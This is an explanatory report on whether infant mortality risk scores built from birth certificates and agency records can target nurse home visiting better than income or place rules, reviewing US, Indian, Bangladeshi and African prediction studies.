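# Using infant mortality risk predictions to target nurse home visiting and other family services

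## Infant deaths, home visiting and risk scores

Infant mortality is death before the first birthday, usually reported as deaths per 1,000 live births. One service meant to lower it is home visiting, in which a nurse or other trained worker visits a family during pregnancy, infancy or both. Home visiting programmes have room for only a small fraction of the families who might use them, so someone has to decide which families to offer a place first. In the United States, that decision depends mostly on where a family lives, how much it earns and how old the mother is. Some researchers and agencies propose using a risk score instead, which ranks newborns by a statistical model's prediction of how likely they are to die in their first year. The model would use administrative records that agencies already collect in running their services, such as birth certificates, benefit files and child protection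 files.

The US infant mortality rate has fallen from 7.57 deaths per 1,000 births in 1995 but is still high for a rich country. The final official count for 2024 was 20,048 deaths among 3.63 million births, or 5.52 per 1,000 (Ely and Driscoll, 2026, *Infant Mortality in the United States, 2024*). The provisional rate for 2025 is 5.36, according to *Transformational Change Takes Time, Dedication*, a summary of government data by the US maternal and infant health charity March of Dimes. Stobbe (2026), in *US infant mortality rate sets a new all-time record*, reported about 19,350 deaths for that year.

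England and Wales had 3.9 deaths per 1,000 in 2024, according to Britain's Office for National Statistics, the ONS. Austria had 3.1 in the same year, in Statistics Austria's *Infant mortality*. For the European Union as a whole, the World Bank series in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for the European Union* stood at 3.17 in 2023, and the French demographic institute INED puts Sweden at 2.5. (Countries do not all define a live birth in quite the same way, so the smallest gaps mean little.)

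Differences in infant mortality within the United States are as large as those between countries. In 2024 the rate ranged from 2.97 deaths per 1,000 live births in New Hampshire to 9.65 in Mississippi. It was 10.98 for infants of Black women and 4.41 for infants of white women. Infants of mothers aged 15 to 19 had a rate of 9.78, compared with 4.65 for infants of mothers in their early thirties.

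### When infants die, and of what

Most infant deaths happen soon after birth. Of the 20,048 infant deaths in 2024, 13,272 were neonatal (in the first 28 days) and 6,776 were post-neonatal (after that but before the first birthday). More than half of the deaths that year occurred in the first seven days.

Prematurity is the main factor in infant deaths. Ely and Driscoll found that 66% of the infants who died were born preterm, before 37 weeks of pregnancy. The 22,774 babies born before 28 weeks made up about 0.6% of all births but about 42% of all infant deaths in the country, because more than a third of them died. Among babies born at 39 or 40 weeks, the rate was 1.55 deaths per 1,000.

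Birth defects were the leading recorded cause of infant death in 2024, accounting for 20.4% of deaths. Disorders related to short gestation and low birth weight followed with 14.6%, then sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with 6.7%, unintentional injuries with 6.2% and complications of the mother's pregnancy with 6.0%. Other causes accounted for nearly half of deaths. The division between SIDS and injury deaths is imprecise because accidental suffocation in bed counts as an injury, and investigators often cannot distinguish it from SIDS. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Quarterly Provisional Estimates of Infant Mortality, 2023-Quarter 4, 2025* (2026) reports that about a third of infant death records first arrive with the cause undetermined or pending. Because of this uncertainty, researchers often group SIDS, suffocation in bed and unexplained deaths as sudden unexpected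 infant death.

Of these causes, sleep-related deaths and injuries are the ones a home visitor could most plausibly prevent, since the visitor can see where the baby sleeps and talk to the parents about it. SIDS and unintentional injuries together killed about 2,600 infants in 2024, or 13% of the total, and some of the unexplained deaths probably belong with them. A visitor could do little about birth defects, because most have formed before the first visit. A visitor who starts early in pregnancy might prevent some premature births by helping women stop smoking or get to their appointments. Starting after delivery is too late for that, and a premature baby's survival then depends on hospital care. The post-neonatal deaths, a third of the total, are therefore a rough ceiling on what a service could affect if it begins once the family is home. The post-neonatal death rate is 4.16 per 1,000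 for infants of Black women and 1.51 for infants of white women, a ratio of 2.8, compared with 2.4 in the first 28 days.

### What home visitors do, and whom they reach

Visitors may be nurses, mental health clinicians, social workers or specially trained paraprofessionals, and they usually come weekly or monthly for six months or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting (MIECHV) Program*. Most of a visit is conversation. The Minnesota Department of Health lists infant sleep, immunisation, shaken baby syndrome, breastfeeding and nutrition among the topics. Visitors also screen the child's development, ask about depression and violence at home, and refer the family to doctors or economic help. Because visitors do not replace the clinic, any effect on deaths has to come through changes in what parents do or through care the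 family would otherwise have missed or received late.

Home visiting programmes follow set models, each with its own staff, schedule and rules. Nurse-Family Partnership, whose randomised trials supply much of the evidence on deaths, sends nurses to low-income first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child's second birthday. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the national home visiting programme, known as MIECHV. Nurse-Family Partnership received 29% of the federal money spent from the 2022 awards, compared with 33% for Parents as Teachers and 25% for Healthy Families America, according to HRSA's *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting Program* (2025). It is the only one of the three built around nurses, so findings about nurses cannot be assumed to apply to every model that MIECHV funds.

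A family qualifies for federally funded visits through a mixture of place, personal circumstances and the rules of the local model. The statute, which the Social Security Administration's *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting Programs* reproduces, requires each state to identify communities with concentrations of problems such as premature birth, infant mortality, poverty, crime, unemployment or child maltreatment. Services go to those communities; in 2024 they covered 1,124 counties, about a third of the country's. Within them, programmes must give priority to these groups:

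- low-income families
- pregnant women under 21
- families with a history of child abuse or neglect, or of contact with child welfare services
- families with a history of substance abuse
- households where someone uses tobacco
- families with low student achievement
- families with a child who has a developmental delay or disability
- current and former members of the armed forces

Home visiting models also have their own eligibility rules. Most services are aimed at young or first-time parents, families with infants and low-income families, according to the National Home Visiting Resource Center's *Who Could Benefit?* (2025). Participation is always voluntary.

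Infant mortality therefore already influences who gets a visitor, but only at the community level. The statute does not require an estimate of each family's risk, and it does not rank the priority groups, apart from giving some extra weight to income and place. HRSA tracks grantees on 19 measures, including breastfeeding, depression screening, preterm birth and safe sleep, but infant death is not one of them.

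Home visiting reaches a small share of families, though the size of that share depends on which families are counted as needing it. HRSA's programme served 75,046 families in 2024, which HRSA estimated was 19% of the roughly 397,000 that were likely eligible and in need. The National Home Visiting Resource Center (2025) counted 284,000 families served by all evidence-based models, regardless of who funded them. That is 1.7% of the 16.9 million pregnant women and families with young children who could benefit, or 3.6% of the high-priority ones if every family served was high-priority.

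According to the National Home Visiting Resource Center's *2025 Home Visiting Yearbook* (2025), 47% of the families who could benefit from home visiting meet at least one priority criterion. That is about eight million families for 284,000 places. Criteria this broad do little to determine which families should get a place, which is probably the best practical argument for some kind of ranking.

Federal funding for home visiting is growing, but it is not allocated according to infant deaths. Congress appropriated $650 million for fiscal 2026 and $800 million for fiscal 2027, the current year and the last that the present law covers. An automatic budget cut reduces these amounts (by 5.7% in fiscal 2026). All of the growth since 2024 has come as matching grants, which a state receives only if it spends its own money. HRSA's *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting (MIECHV) Program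 Grant Awards* bases the ceiling for each state's basic grant on its share of the country's young children, and the ceiling for its matching grant on its share of the country's young children in poverty. Mississippi, which has the highest infant mortality rate of any state, requested no matching money in 2024 or 2025.

Many families also enrol too late for visits to prevent the earliest deaths. Half of all infant deaths occur in the first week, but only 29% of the adults in the federal programme in 2024 were pregnant when they enrolled. The rest joined after a birth, often more than a week later.

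### How a risk score is built and judged

Building a score starts with births whose outcome is already known. In the United States, the natural source is the file that Ely and Driscoll used. States send the National Center for Health Statistics the matching birth and death certificate numbers for infants who died, and the centre links the two certificates. Each death record then includes the mother's age, the length of the pregnancy, the birth weight and other facts from the birth certificate. The centre linked 98.8% of infant deaths for 2024. A state or county can add its own benefit or child protection files by matching names and dates of birth.

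The analyst then has to decide what to predict, and when. The outcome may be death itself or a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm that matters. For example, Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers families support according to a score that predicts later foster-care placement. Gestation and birth weight are the strongest predictors, but a score that takes them from the birth certificate is available only after the birth. A score calculated during pregnancy comes early enough to act on but has to leave them out.

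Next comes the fitting. A common method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of death, p, from the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the birth, and a computer picks the weights, the b's, that best fit the past deaths. If x₁ is 1 when the mother is under 20 and 0 otherwise, a weight of 0.7 would mean that the odds of death are about twice as high for her baby as for an otherwise identical one, since e^0.7 is about 2. Other methods, such as large collections of decision trees, allow facts to combine in more complicated ways. With any method, the analyst should test the model on births not used to fit it, ideally from a later year, because a model with many variables can match chance patterns in the old data that will not recur. An agency then scores each new birth, sorts the scores and offers places from the highest down until none remain.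 The cut-off therefore depends on the number of places, and a family just above it may still be at very low risk.

Accuracy is useless for judging these models because about 180 infants survive for every one who dies. A model that predicted survival for every infant would be right 99.4% of the time without identifying any at risk. Researchers report three other measures, which are easier to follow with a hypothetical county that has 10,000 births a year, 50 infant deaths and 500 home visiting places. The county offers those places to the 500 families with the highest risk scores.

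| | Infant died | Infant survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 500 highest scores | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other births | 30 | 9,470 | 9,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of all deaths that the score had flagged, which here is 20 of 50, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged families whose infant dies, which is 20 of 500, or 4%. Although 4% is low, it is eight times the county's base rate, the share of all infants who die, which is 0.5%. Precision could not have exceeded 10%, because there were 500 places to fill and only 50 deaths. The other 480 flagged infants would have survived with or without a visitor, which matters for what an agency tells flagged families.

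AUC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one infant who died and one who survived, in which the infant who died has the higher score. The 50 infants who died and the 9,950 who survived form 497,500 pairs. If the infant who died has the higher score in 398,000 of them, the AUC is 398,000 / 497,500 = 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. A good AUC can still mislead an agency with few places, because it averages over all scores while the agency acts only on the highest.

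None of these measures counts lives saved. Using a risk score to target visits can save lives only if four conditions hold. Records must be able to predict the deaths, and the service must be able to prevent deaths of that kind. The particular families the score selects must also benefit, which their high risk does not guarantee. For example, a score that mostly selects babies born at 25 weeks would identify many who die, but a visitor could prevent few of those deaths. Finally, a visitor must reach the family in time, and the family must accept the service.

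In the invented county, these conditions quickly reduce the number of deaths that visits can prevent. Suppose 10 of the 20 deaths among flagged families happen in the first week, before anyone has visited. If half of the other 10 families accept visits, the visits could prevent at most 5 deaths. If they prevent one in five of those, the county saves one infant a year with its 500 places. Allocating the same places by lottery, with the same assumptions about timing, take-up and effect, would save one infant every eight years.

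## Retrospective studies of which deaths birth records can predict

Retrospective studies score past births whose outcomes are already known. They test only the first condition for saving lives with a risk score, that records can predict infant deaths. In several of them, facts recorded at birth were enough to identify most of the infants who died. But a home visitor could not prevent most of the deaths that are easiest to predict.

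### Twelve million birth certificates

Saravanou, Noelke and colleagues (2019), in *Infant Mortality Prediction using Birth Certificate Data*, used about 12 million US birth certificates from 2000 to 2002, including those of 83,000 infants who died before their first birthday. Each certificate has 128 variables on the parents, the pregnancy, the delivery and the newborn's condition. Saravanou and colleagues suggest that predictions like theirs could direct social services, such as nurse home visits, to the children at highest risk.

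These data include about 145 survivors for every infant who died, so a model can learn to predict survival for everyone. Saravanou and colleagues addressed this by discarding survivors from two of the three training sets they made from the 2000 and 2001 births. Each set had all 55,500 deaths. One had an equal number of survivors, one had about ten times as many survivors as deaths, and one had all eight million survivors. They then tested every model on all 2002 births, about 4 million infants, of whom 27,500 died.

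Discarding survivors from the training data makes the predicted risks too high unless the analyst corrects for the sampling. If a model is trained on ten survivors per death, an infant with average odds of dying of 1 to 145 gets predicted odds of about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of dying. The ranking of infants changes little, so an agency could still use it to allocate places, but no one should show parents the uncorrected risks.

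On these training sets they tried four machine-learning methods:

- Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats each fact on the certificate as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together
- a one-class support vector machine, which learns the outline of one group and treats anything outside it as different
- boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees (1,250 in this case), each correcting the errors of the ones before
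- a neural network with three hidden layers

They compared these with linear and logistic regression, the usual tools of epidemiologists. They tuned their models for recall because they considered missing a high-risk infant worse than flagging a low-risk one.

Boosted trees did best when trained on the set with ten survivors per death. With the whole certificate as input, recall was 0.77, precision was 0.06 and AUC was 0.85. With birth weight alone, recall was 0.67, precision was the same and AUC was 0.80. Adding the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's colour, pulse, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing in the first minutes after birth, raised recall to 0.70, and adding all the other variables raised it to 0.77. Nine of the twenty most useful variables describe the mother, such as her education, age and marital status, but birth weight and the Apgar score ranked highest.

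A recall of 0.77 means that the model flagged about 21,000 of the 27,500 infants who died. A precision of 0.06 means that it flagged about 350,000 births in total, and about 330,000 of those infants survived. The flagged births outnumber the families served by the federal home visiting programme by more than four to one, so no agency could visit everyone on such a list. Other models in the same test flagged far fewer births. The table gives the published recall and precision for four of them, with approximate counts calculated from those figures.

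| Model and input | Recall | Precision | Deaths found | Births flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, whole certificate | 0.77 | 0.06 | 21,200 | 353,000 |
| Boosted trees, birth weight only | 0.67 | 0.06 | 18,400 | 307,000 |
| Logistic regression, whole certificate | 0.56 | 0.28 | 15,400 | 55,000 |
| Neural network, birth weight only | 0.48 | 0.43 | 13,200 | 31,000 |

An agency with few places would be more interested in the last two rows. Logistic regression found more than half of the deaths by flagging 55,000 births, or 1.4% of the total. Saravanou and colleagues conclude that boosted trees outperform the methods epidemiologists use, and they report an AUC of only 0.77 for this logistic regression. However, their AUCs for both methods match the average of the model's recall and the share of survivors it left unflagged, which is what AUC becomes when it is calculated from yes-or-no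 flags instead of scores. With an outcome this rare, that calculation favours models that flag more births. When they trained logistic regression on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, it flagged more births, and its recall was 0.75 and its AUC was 0.83. The advantage of boosted trees is therefore probably small.

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, got a similar result from newer births with a simple model, a logistic regression with twelve variables. They fitted it to a sample of 2013 births and tested it on 100,000 births from 2014, where its AUC was 0.85. Flagging every birth with a predicted risk of at least 5% selected about 1,400 births, including 280 of the 561 infants who died (recall 0.50, precision 0.20).

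Foo and Chang also asked how much data it takes to be confident that a particular birth's risk is above the cut-off. They fitted the model to 300,000 births with 1,660 deaths and looked at the births that might plausibly have a risk above 5%, about 2% of the total. For 41% of these, the estimate was still too uncertain to tell whether the risk was above 5%. Their method is deliberately cautious, and the 5% cut-off is only an illustration. A county with 10,000 births a year would need 30 years of records to reach 300,000 births, so it would do better to start from a national model and check it against local deaths.

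### Why the late deaths are hard to find

Saravanou and colleagues also broke down their best model's results by age at death and by cause. The figures they call accuracy are recall, because each group consists only of infants who died.

| Group of deaths | Recall |
|---|---|
| **Age at death** | |
| Under 1 hour | 0.99 |
| 1 to 23 hours | 0.98 |
| 1 to 6 days | 0.89 |
| 7 to 27 days | 0.77 |
| 28 days to 1 year | 0.48 |
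| **Cause of death** | |
| Short gestation or poor growth in the womb | 0.995 |
| Complications of the mother's pregnancy | 0.99 |
| Other causes | 0.94 |
| Birth defects | 0.81 |
| Diseases and disorders | 0.61 |
| Sudden infant death syndrome, necrotising enterocolitis and external causes | 0.30 |

The model identified nearly all of the deaths in the first day, when no home visitor could have helped. Recall fell with age and was lowest, at 0.30, for the group of causes that includes sleep-related deaths and injuries. That group also includes necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that mainly affects premature newborns, whom the model flags easily. Recall for sudden infant death and injuries alone, the deaths a visitor might prevent, was therefore probably below 0.30.

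This pattern follows from what a birth certificate contains. Birth weight, gestation, the Apgar score and ventilator use can show that a baby is in danger at birth. A full-term baby who suffocates on a sofa at three months may have had an ordinary certificate, because the events that led to the death had not happened yet. Some facts on the certificate, such as the mother's age and whether she smoked, are loosely related to these later deaths.

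The way the models are fitted probably adds to the problem, because most infant deaths are neonatal and a model that treats all deaths alike mostly learns to predict those. An analyst who wanted to guide home visits could fit a model only to deaths after 28 days. *Predictive modeling of infant mortality* (Saravanou, Noelke and colleagues, 2021), the later journal version of the study, took a step in this direction by predicting when an infant would die as well as whether.

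Still, the original model predicted late deaths much better than chance. The roughly 9% of births it flagged included 48% of the deaths after 28 days. If a third of the 27,500 deaths came that late, as in 2024, the model flagged about 4,400 of them. That is roughly one late death for every 80 flagged families, or five times the average rate. Some of these infants were probably very premature babies who never left hospital, so a home visitor could not have helped their families, but the records do not show how many there were.

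### Washington State's two models

Washington State has tested whether linking birth certificates to other state agency records helps predict infant deaths. Patton, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Infants at Risk of Adverse Outcomes Using Administrative Data*, studied 259,649 infants born in fiscal years 2010 to 2015 to mothers on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. They linked the birth certificates to records of medical claims, food benefits, arrests, homelessness and child protection. Of these infants, 829 died before their first birthday, or 3.19 per 1,000. The researchers fitted a model to a random 70% of the births and used it to score the remaining 77,894.

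They then sorted those births into ten equal groups by score. The death rate was 16.2 per 1,000 in the top tenth and 0.8 in the bottom tenth, a ratio of 21. The rates for the ten groups imply that the top tenth contained about 55% of all the deaths, though more than 98% of infants in that group survived. The next two tenths had rates of 4.6 and 2.6. In the remaining seven tenths, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 with no clear trend, so for most families the score barely distinguished who was at greater risk. About a fifth of the deaths occurred in these seven groups.

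The extra files contributed little, because the strongest predictors were medical facts about the newborn. Patton and colleagues report odds ratios, which give how many times higher the odds of death are when a factor is present and the other factors are held equal. The largest, 14.4, was for a diagnosis category that covers chromosomal abnormalities and developmental disorders. The odds ratio was 6.6 for a low Apgar score, 3.3 for low birth weight, 2.5 for a transfer to another hospital, 1.7 for preterm birth and 1.4 for a mental health condition in the mother in the previous year. Smoking, substance use, arrests, domestic violence, homelessness and earlier contact with child welfare had no statistically significant link to death in this model.

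This does not mean that smoking in pregnancy is harmless. If smoking raises the risk of death by making babies smaller, that effect will show up under birth weight in a model that includes it. The facts that best identify the infants who die may also differ from the causes that a service could change. The model was fitted to fewer than 600 deaths, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

Patton and colleagues conclude that prevention should focus on pregnancy, before the newborn's health is settled. They suggest using the next model to look for risk factors that agencies can measure early in pregnancy and that predict both poor newborn health and death.

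Their second model used the same births and files to predict whether child protective services would open a case before the child's fourth birthday. This happened to 64% of children in the top tenth of scores and about 2% in the bottom tenth. The strongest predictor was the mother's own contact with the child welfare system in the year before the birth (odds ratio 4.8). Four or more earlier births (2.9) and a newborn diagnosis of drug or alcohol exposure (2.6) also predicted a case. Older and better-educated mothers had lower risk. Smoking, homelessness, arrests and domestic violence, which had dropped out of the mortality model, all predicted a child protection case.

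Agencies already have most of these facts on file before the baby is born, so a child protection score could come early enough for a visitor to act on. Patton and colleagues suggest developing a short list of such factors to identify pregnant women to prioritise for home visiting. However, the two models identify different kinds of families. Among the infants with the highest child protection scores, 86% had a normal birth weight, while low birth weight was one of the main predictors of death. Child protection contact is also a proxy outcome, since it shows that someone reported a family and an agency responded. The Washington study does not show that the families this score selects are also the ones whose infants die of preventable causes, and an agency would need that evidence to use the score to prevent infant deaths.

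### Earlier predictions are less accurate

Predicting in pregnancy, as Washington advises, means doing without the strongest predictors. In *A prediction model for neonatal mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, Houweling, van Klaveren and colleagues (2018) measured how much this weakens prediction. They used 49,632 live births and 1,742 neonatal deaths at four sites in India, Nepal and Bangladesh where field workers recorded every birth in the area. They fitted three models to the same births, each using only the facts available at a particular moment.

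The useful predictors at the start of pregnancy were the mother's age, education and household wealth, the time since her last birth, and whether this was her first pregnancy. Predictions based on them had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC was 0.73 at the start of delivery. Most of the improvement came from knowing whether labour had begun early, since prematurity multiplied the odds of death by 11. Knowing whether the mother was carrying twins or triplets also helped.

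The model's AUC was 0.85 five minutes after birth, when it could use the baby's condition. A baby who was breathing poorly, blue or barely moving had ten times the odds of death of one in good condition. Prematurity, multiple birth and poor condition at five minutes were enough to identify 9% of births that accounted for 60% of the deaths.

Houweling and colleagues checked these figures by fitting the models at three sites and testing them at the fourth. The AUCs fell only slightly, to 0.58, 0.73 and 0.83. The last may still be too high, because mothers described the births about six weeks later, and those whose babies had died may have remembered the baby's condition as worse than it was. Neonatal mortality at these sites ranged from 9 to 59 per 1,000 and many of the births took place at home, so the exact AUCs may not apply to a US county. The pattern very likely does, because prematurity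 is the main factor in infant deaths in the United States too.

On this evidence, a score calculated early enough for home visits to help prevent a premature birth is only slightly better than guessing. A score calculated just after birth is much more accurate, but mainly because it reflects harm that has already happened. An agency could calculate both scores and add newly identified families to the programme after the birth.

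### Leakage and false alerts

A retrospective study can also make a score look better than it would be in use. The usual reason is data leakage, in which a model is fitted or tested with information it would not have when an agency used it. The simplest form is a predictor that reveals the outcome. For example, a baby who dies an hour after birth cannot have a check-up the following week, so a model that includes check-ups may learn that babies without them die, when in some cases the death is why there was no check-up. Washington's mortality model has a milder version of the problem. Its strongest predictor was a diagnosis made at any time in the first month, which an agency would not have on the day of birth and which an infant who died that day had little chance to receive.

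Mukherjee, Khan and Ali (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled and Survey-Weighted Machine Learning for Neonatal Mortality Risk Prediction*, tried to prevent leakage in a study of 33,338 children from a 2019–2021 survey in three Indian states. They sorted the predictors by when they become available and fitted separate models for pregnancy, for delivery, and for the full set of predictors, which includes care after birth. They treated the last model as an upper limit and did not propose it as a warning system.

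Mukherjee and colleagues also prevented two less obvious kinds of leakage. Children in the same family share a home, a mother and an income, so a model can do well on a child because it has already seen a sibling. The team therefore kept each household entirely in either the fitting data or the test data. Washington's random split of individual infants could have put siblings in both. Information can also leak while the data are being prepared, for example if an analyst fills gaps with averages calculated from all the children, including those in the test data. The team did all such preparation on the fitting data alone.

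With these controls, the AUC was 0.69 in pregnancy, 0.78 at delivery and 0.77 with everything included, so information from after the birth did not improve the ranking. Prediction was again weakest in pregnancy. The pregnancy figure is higher than Houweling's 0.59, but the two are not directly comparable because the Indian model also used the mother's health, earlier failed pregnancies and antenatal care.

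Mukherjee and colleagues set the selected model's cut-off to find about 80% of neonatal deaths, and it found 81% in the test data. To do this, it flagged about half of all the babies, about 16 for each death it found (a precision of 0.063). The US birth certificate model had almost the same precision, but deaths were about five times as common in the Indian test data, so Mukherjee's model improved much less on choosing babies at random.

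The model's performance also varied by state. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to two states and tested it on the third, the AUC was 0.82 in Chhattisgarh, 0.79 in Uttarakhand and 0.73 in Bihar. The cut-off transferred even less well, and in Bihar it flagged roughly three quarters of the babies. They conclude that, because of the false alerts, the score is suitable only for cheap follow-up, such as a second look at the record or extra counselling. Two years of home visits cost much more.

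Many studies pool several years of data and test the model on a random held-out sample instead of on later births, which can be misleading in a similar way. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, compared the two approaches on four Bangladeshi surveys from 2011 to 2022. They predicted deaths before age five, 91% of which occurred in the first year.

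The AUC was 0.775 with the surveys shuffled together, but fell to 0.730 when the model was fitted to the 2011 and 2014 surveys and tested on the 2022 survey. The workload for a programme changed proportionally more. If health workers followed up the tenth of children with the highest scores, they would see 5.6 children for each death in that group based on the shuffled test, and 7.6 based on the test on later births. In the later test, that tenth included 43% of the deaths in the 2022 survey.

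Most of this gap probably arose because the 2022 deaths were rarer and harder to predict than the earlier ones, not because of leakage. Fahim and colleagues compared the two models on the children who appeared in both tests and found almost no difference. When they fitted and tested models within a single survey, the AUC was 0.77 for 2011 and 0.67 for 2022. They suggest, cautiously, that as a country gets richer, its remaining infant deaths depend less on circumstances a household survey can record, such as schooling and birth spacing. If they are right, family circumstances would predict even fewer of the deaths in a country like the United States.

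More elaborate methods made little difference in either study. In Bangladesh, a neural network and a logistic regression each placed 152 of the 355 deaths in the top tenth of scores, and boosted trees placed 149 there. In India, boosted trees did somewhat better than logistic regression, but none of the additional techniques that Mukherjee and colleagues tried, including adding artificial death records to balance the data, clearly improved the results. An agency can therefore reasonably choose a model that its staff can understand.

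### Facts missing from birth records

Most of the newer models also predict deaths in the first 28 days. In Brazil, *Reducing inequalities using an unbiased machine learning approach to identify births* reports that the 5% of births with the highest scores included over 85% of neonatal deaths from preventable causes. Batista, Diniz and colleagues (2021), in *Neonatal mortality prediction with routinely collected data*, modelled 7,282 neonatal deaths among 1.2 million births in São Paulo. Mbinda, Kananura and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding drivers of neonatal mortality in Zimbabwe*, modelled neonatal deaths using survey data on 16,941 births. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* covers 46 studies from 2018 to 2024 and finds that few were tested enough in clinical practice and many would be difficult to reproduce. These models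 could help hospitals decide which newborns need closer care, but they have little to offer a programme whose visits begin once the baby is home.

Some of the information researchers use to predict sudden infant death is not in birth records. Polavarapu, Klonoff-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Risk Score to Predict Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, stated that no effective prediction model for the syndrome yet existed. They built a score from data on 291 infants who had died of it and 242 healthy infants, using parent interviews, medical records and death certificates. The factors they tested included exposure to tobacco smoke and sleeping position, which a birth certificate cannot record for a baby who has not yet gone home. The data are from 1989 to 1992, before the US campaign urging parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, so the weights in the score may no longer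 be right.

McIntosh, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of the Safe Sleep Calculator*, collected this information during routine care. They turned the results of five international studies of sudden infant death into a web tool and tested it at the six-week check-up in New Zealand clinics. At six weeks a clinician can ask about the baby's actual situation, but some infants have already died. Someone also has to see each family before it can be scored, so an agency could use this kind of screening to choose which families get further visits, but not to choose which families to contact in the first place.

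## Simulations comparing risk scores with simpler eligibility rules

An agency considering a risk score already has some way of choosing families, such as an income limit, a paper form or a list of counties. A score is worth adopting only if it selects families better than the existing rule does for the same number of places. Researchers can test this by applying both rules to past births with known outcomes and counting how many of the deaths, or other bad outcomes, fall in the group each rule selects. These simulations measure only selection, not the effect of visits, because no family in them receives one.

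### Illinois and its paper form

In 2013 the Illinois Department of Human Services started Better Birth Outcomes, a programme for pregnant women with several risk factors. A social worker or nurse saw each woman monthly, at home or in a clinic. Just over 2,000 women took part in 2014, according to the DSSG Fellowship, a data science training programme whose fellows worked with the department. Staff chose participants with a 17-item questionnaire on topics such as housing, smoking and weight before pregnancy. Every item counted equally, so homelessness added the same amount to a woman's score as obesity.

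*Machine Learning for Social Services* (2017) compared this form with statistical models, using the department's records on 6,457 women from July 2014 to May 2015. The models predicted adverse births, a category that usually includes preterm birth, low birth weight, serious complications and death in the first year. Several machine learning methods performed about equally well, with precision up to 36% higher than the existing form's. A revised paper form improved precision by up to 22%.

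These gains are relative, so if 30 of every 100 women selected by the old form had an adverse birth, the revised form would raise that to about 37 and the best model to about 41. The revised form, which a caseworker can score by hand, therefore achieves roughly 60% of the best model's improvement. According to the study, better selection would bring services to an estimated 100 to 170 more high-risk women a year. The ratio of 100 to 170 is close to the ratio of the two relative gains, 22% and 36%, so the lower figure is probably for the revised form.

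The Illinois comparison is the closest of these to the decision a US agency faces, because it tested risk scores against a form already in use and scored women during pregnancy. But it predicted preterm birth, which is much more common than infant death. About one in ten Illinois births was preterm, while about one in 180 US infants dies. The same methods would have much lower precision for infant deaths, and the study does not show that they would outperform the form by the same margin.

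### Risk scores against poverty rules

Many programmes for mothers and infants choose families by income. *Better individual-level risk models can improve the targeting and life-saving potential* (Hazlett, Ramos and Smith, 2023) tested how well that works in 22 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. The study used household survey records of births over the previous five years, and up to 25 facts that a health worker could generally know before a birth, such as the mother's age and education, local malaria and whether an earlier child had died. It fitted four kinds of model in each country and averaged their predictions.

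For comparison, they built a rule from household wealth alone. It was a generous version of a poverty rule because it gave priority to whichever tenth of the wealth ranking had the highest death rate, even if that was not the poorest. They fitted everything on 80% of the births and made every choice before looking at the other 20%. The table gives the average share of infant deaths in that 20% that occurred in the highest-risk groups.

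| Rule | Deaths in the top tenth | Deaths in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 10% | 20% |
| Wealth only | 12% | 24% |
| Logistic regression with all the facts | 17% | 30% |
| Average of four models | 21% | 34% |

On average, selecting births by household wealth did little better than selecting them at random. The tenth of births that the combined model ranked as highest risk included between 15% and about 30% of deaths, depending on the country. In Rwanda and Lesotho, the wealth rule identified more deaths than the model when each selected a fifth of births, but those results deserve little weight because a fifth of Lesotho's births contained only about 29 deaths. The model's average across countries is more reliable, though it may be slightly too high for two reasons. Hazlett and colleagues split the data by birth, so siblings could be in both the training and test data,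 and the surveys recorded each household's circumstances after the birth rather than before it.

Hazlett and colleagues estimate the lives saved by multiplying the number of deaths in the population by the share of them in the selected group and by the fraction of those deaths that the service prevents. Suppose there are 100,000 births with 6,000 deaths, and a service with 10,000 places prevents one in ten deaths among those selected. Random choice would save 60 lives, the wealth rule 72 and the combined model 126. This comparison assumes that the service is equally effective whichever rule selects the families. If it worked only 57% as well for the families that the model picks as for those that the wealth rule picks, the model would have no advantage. Hazlett and colleagues could not check this assumption because the surveys did not record causes of death.

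The gap looked wider in India. Ramos, Weiss and Heymann (2018), in *Improving program targeting to combat early-life mortality by identifying high-risk births*, used 73,320 births from a 1998–99 national survey to estimate each infant's risk of death from the mother's age and education, household wealth and district. They grouped births that shared all these characteristics and assigned places to the riskiest groups first until they had covered a fifth of all births. That fifth contained 57% of the infant deaths, compared with 30% in the poorest fifth. Targeting the poorest births captured fewer deaths because risk varied so much within each wealth group. The average risk in the poorest fifth was 8%, but 15% of births in better-off families had a higher risk than that.

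The figure of 57% is probably too high. The survey covered 436 districts, with about 168 births and perhaps 11 deaths in each. Three age groups, four levels of education and five of wealth make 60 combinations, so a typical combination in a typical district had fewer than three births. The model pulls the estimates for tiny groups towards the average, which limits the problem, but some of the selected groups must have ranked high because a death or two happened to occur in them. Ramos and colleagues describe no test on births that the model had not seen. When they made every district in a state give priority to the same groups, the share fell to 40%, and with one rule for the whole country it was 38%. The national rule relies on groups of about 1,200 births, so 38% against 30% is the safer estimate of the gain.

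*Leave no child behind* made the same comparison for deaths before age five in 67 developing countries. In every country, the highest-risk fifth of children had more deaths than the poorest fifth, from 26% more in Mali to over 550% more in Guyana. The Guyana figure is odd because the highest-risk fifth can't account for more than 100% of deaths, so the poorest fifth must have accounted for under 16%, less than its share of births. Either poor children in Guyana were unusually safe or, more likely, the survey recorded too few deaths for a reliable comparison.

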